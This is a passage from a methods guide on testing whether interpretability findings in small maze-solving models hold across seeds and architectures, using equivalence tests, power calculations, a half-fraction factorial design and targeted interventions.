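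|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00145 |
| Six layers | 0.17, 0.21, 0.24, 0.25, 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.00175 |

The difference is 0.03, the standard error is 0.025 and the critical value of $t$ is about 1.86, so the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. This lies within a margin of 0.10, so the two models are equivalent by that standard. If the margin is 0.05, the data don't settle the question, because the interval extends beyond the margin and an ordinary test finds no significant difference either ($p \approx 0.27$).

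With two seeds per model and the same spread, the interval would extend about 0.12 on either side of the difference, so the models could not pass at a margin of 0.10 even if their averages were identical. Any difference below about 0.17 would be non-significant in an ordinary test, so a researcher who relied on that test could report "no difference" when the ratio had nearly doubled.

An earlier experiment by Knopov and Shvai compared two training methods with two runs each. The scores were within 0.006 of each other, but the test could not establish equivalence at a margin of 0.01. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that an experiment of that size had about a 3% chance of establishing it. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

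For a chance $\pi$ of success when there is no true difference, the approximate number of runs per model is

$$n \ge \frac{2\tau^2\left(z_{0.95}+z_{(1+\pi)/2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between runs and $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution. For $\pi = 0.8$ the squared bracket is about 8.6. With the average variance in the example, 0.0016, a margin of 0.05 needs 11 runs, or 12 after a correction for small samples. A margin of 0.10 needs only three by the formula, but Knopov and Shvai don't trust it below five and advise rounding up. The variance itself has to come from somewhere, and two runs are a very poor guide to it. In their own case, the uncertainty about the variance meant that the true requirement could be anywhere from 4 to 3,542 runs.

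Testing each model on more mazes can't replace more training runs. The shaded bands in Fang and Rajan's attribution plots show the variation across 50 mazes for one trained model. More mazes would narrow the bands but wouldn't show whether models trained from other seeds give the same result. In one of Knopov and Shvai's simulations, 95% intervals that ignored variation between runs contained the true difference only about 53% of the time.

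The researcher has to justify the margin and set it before seeing the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five versions of a language model that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Five of the 10 pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all 10 were at 0.03. The paper also includes a deliberately different version to check that the test can detect a difference. This version's loss was lower by 0.025 to 0.041, so it correctly fails the equivalence test at 0.03. But it would pass at 0.05, the largest margin the paper reports, which suggests that 0.05 is too wide to be informative.

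*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) applies the method to interpretability, comparing two kinds of decoder across ten models. It sets the margin at 0.03, twice the tolerance it already used for treating layers as equally good. For the maze, the margin should be based on the claim. A margin of 0.10 is defensible if the argument against planning would look just as strong with a ratio of 0.30 as with 0.20.

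To claim that the ratio stays below a half, it is enough to show that each variant's upper confidence limit is below 0.5. The invented six-layer models easily meet this standard, with a limit of 0.27. The stronger claim that changing the depth makes no meaningful difference needs an equivalence test.

### A design for the four changes

Two settings each for stimuli, width, depth and training data give 16 combinations, or 80 runs with five seeds per combination. If every model were the baseline's size, each run would take 1.5 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs), for a total of 240 GPU-hours. With the longer training times assumed earlier for the larger models, the total is about 1,350 GPU-hours.

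A half fraction needs 40 runs. One good choice is to keep the eight combinations with an even number of changes from the baseline.

| Changes from the baseline | Training time relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Stimuli and depth | 2 |
| Stimuli and data | 2 |
| Stimuli and width | 4 |
| Depth and data | 4 |
| Width and depth | 8 |
| Width and data | 8 |
| All four | 16 |

With five seeds each, these take about 675 GPU-hours. Each factor is at its baseline setting in 20 runs and changed in the other 20. If the runs vary as much as in the attribution example, 20 runs per setting are more than enough to test each factor's average effect at a margin of 0.05. Changing one factor at a time would take 60 runs for the same margin, with 12 for the baseline and 12 for each of the four variants.

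Running only eight of the sixteen combinations makes some effects impossible to separate. If −1 stands for a factor's baseline setting and +1 for its changed setting, the product of the four numbers is +1 in all eight combinations, so stimuli times depth always equals width times data. The design therefore can't separate the stimuli-depth interaction from the width-data interaction. Nor can it separate stimuli-width from depth-data, or stimuli-data from width-depth. Each factor's own effect is also mixed with the three-way interaction among the other factors, which researchers usually assume to be small.

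Sometimes a researcher can still easily guess which pair of factors is responsible. In the earlier example, the branching layout disappeared only when the stimuli were uncorrelated and the model had six layers, so stimuli and depth would each show an average effect, while width and data would not. But if extra depth helped with one kind of stimuli and hurt equally with the other, the average effects of stimuli and depth would both be zero, and the researcher would need runs from the other half of the design to find the pair.

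### Changing the reference and intervening

The attribution method itself could produce agreement across all 16 combinations. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that a conclusion about importance can be stable and still concern the wrong kind of relevance. As the corridor example showed, zeroing only the actions can hide memories that the model needs, so at least one other reference should replace whole memories.

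Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the strength of an intervention as well as its type. When they added noise to GPT-2 small's input, the circuits they found depended on the amount of noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an intermediate level. They argue that researchers have to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

The final test is to predict what the model will do when its activity is changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of why removing parts may not be enough. Two units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output, which fits "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" equally well. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out "B does it". Setting B to 1 while the input is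 0 rules out "A does it" in the same way.

The equivalent in the tree maze would be to plant a false tag. In each model, the researcher would find the direction in activity that separates memories on the path from those off it. They would then choose a junction off the path, where the model would normally head back towards the root, and add this direction to the memory of stepping from that junction to its left child. If the model uses tags as Fang and Rajan propose, it should now turn left. Adding a random direction of the same size should not make it turn left. The deeper variants may read the tags in a different layer, so the researcher should try each layer and correct for the number of attempts.

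### When there isn't time for all this

A researcher exploring a new model could reasonably consider hundreds of GPU-hours too much for a hypothesis they may soon discard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them, and Fang and Rajan describe their account as a mechanistic hypothesis. But the exemption doesn't cover a claim that a finding survives changes to the model, because that is a claim about the result of a test.

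Most of the protection is cheap in any case. A minimum set would be:

- one written sentence stating the claim and what would refute it
- 20 untrained networks and a set of shuffled mazes
- all the seeds that the researcher has already trained
- a second reference input, one that changes whole memories
- one intervention whose result the explanation predicts in advance

None of these checks requires training a new model. With a little more time, the most useful addition would be to train five seeds of a six-layer model with uncorrelated stimuli, which would take about 30 GPU-hours, because there is a specific reason to doubt that the finding holds for that combination.

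### When a check fails

The right response depends on which check failed. If untrained networks show the same pattern, the pattern is no longer evidence for the claim, though the claim may still be true. If an equivalence interval crosses the margin, the result is unresolved. More seeds may settle it, but the researcher should choose the new number before running them, since adding seeds until the test passes makes a false pass more likely.

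When a finding fails in a variant, the researcher often needs to make a weaker claim, such as that the branches appear somewhere in the network, not necessarily in the first layer. If the weaker claim also fails in some variants, the researcher can state the range in which it holds, such as "three or four layers, at a width of 512, in tree mazes", so that others know when they can rely on it.

A finding's failure to hold in other models is sometimes more interesting than the finding itself. Suppose that the false tags redirect three-layer models but have no effect on six-layer ones, which instead follow the route after the query arrives. The next step would be to train four- and five-layer models to investigate what makes a network switch from storing results to planning.
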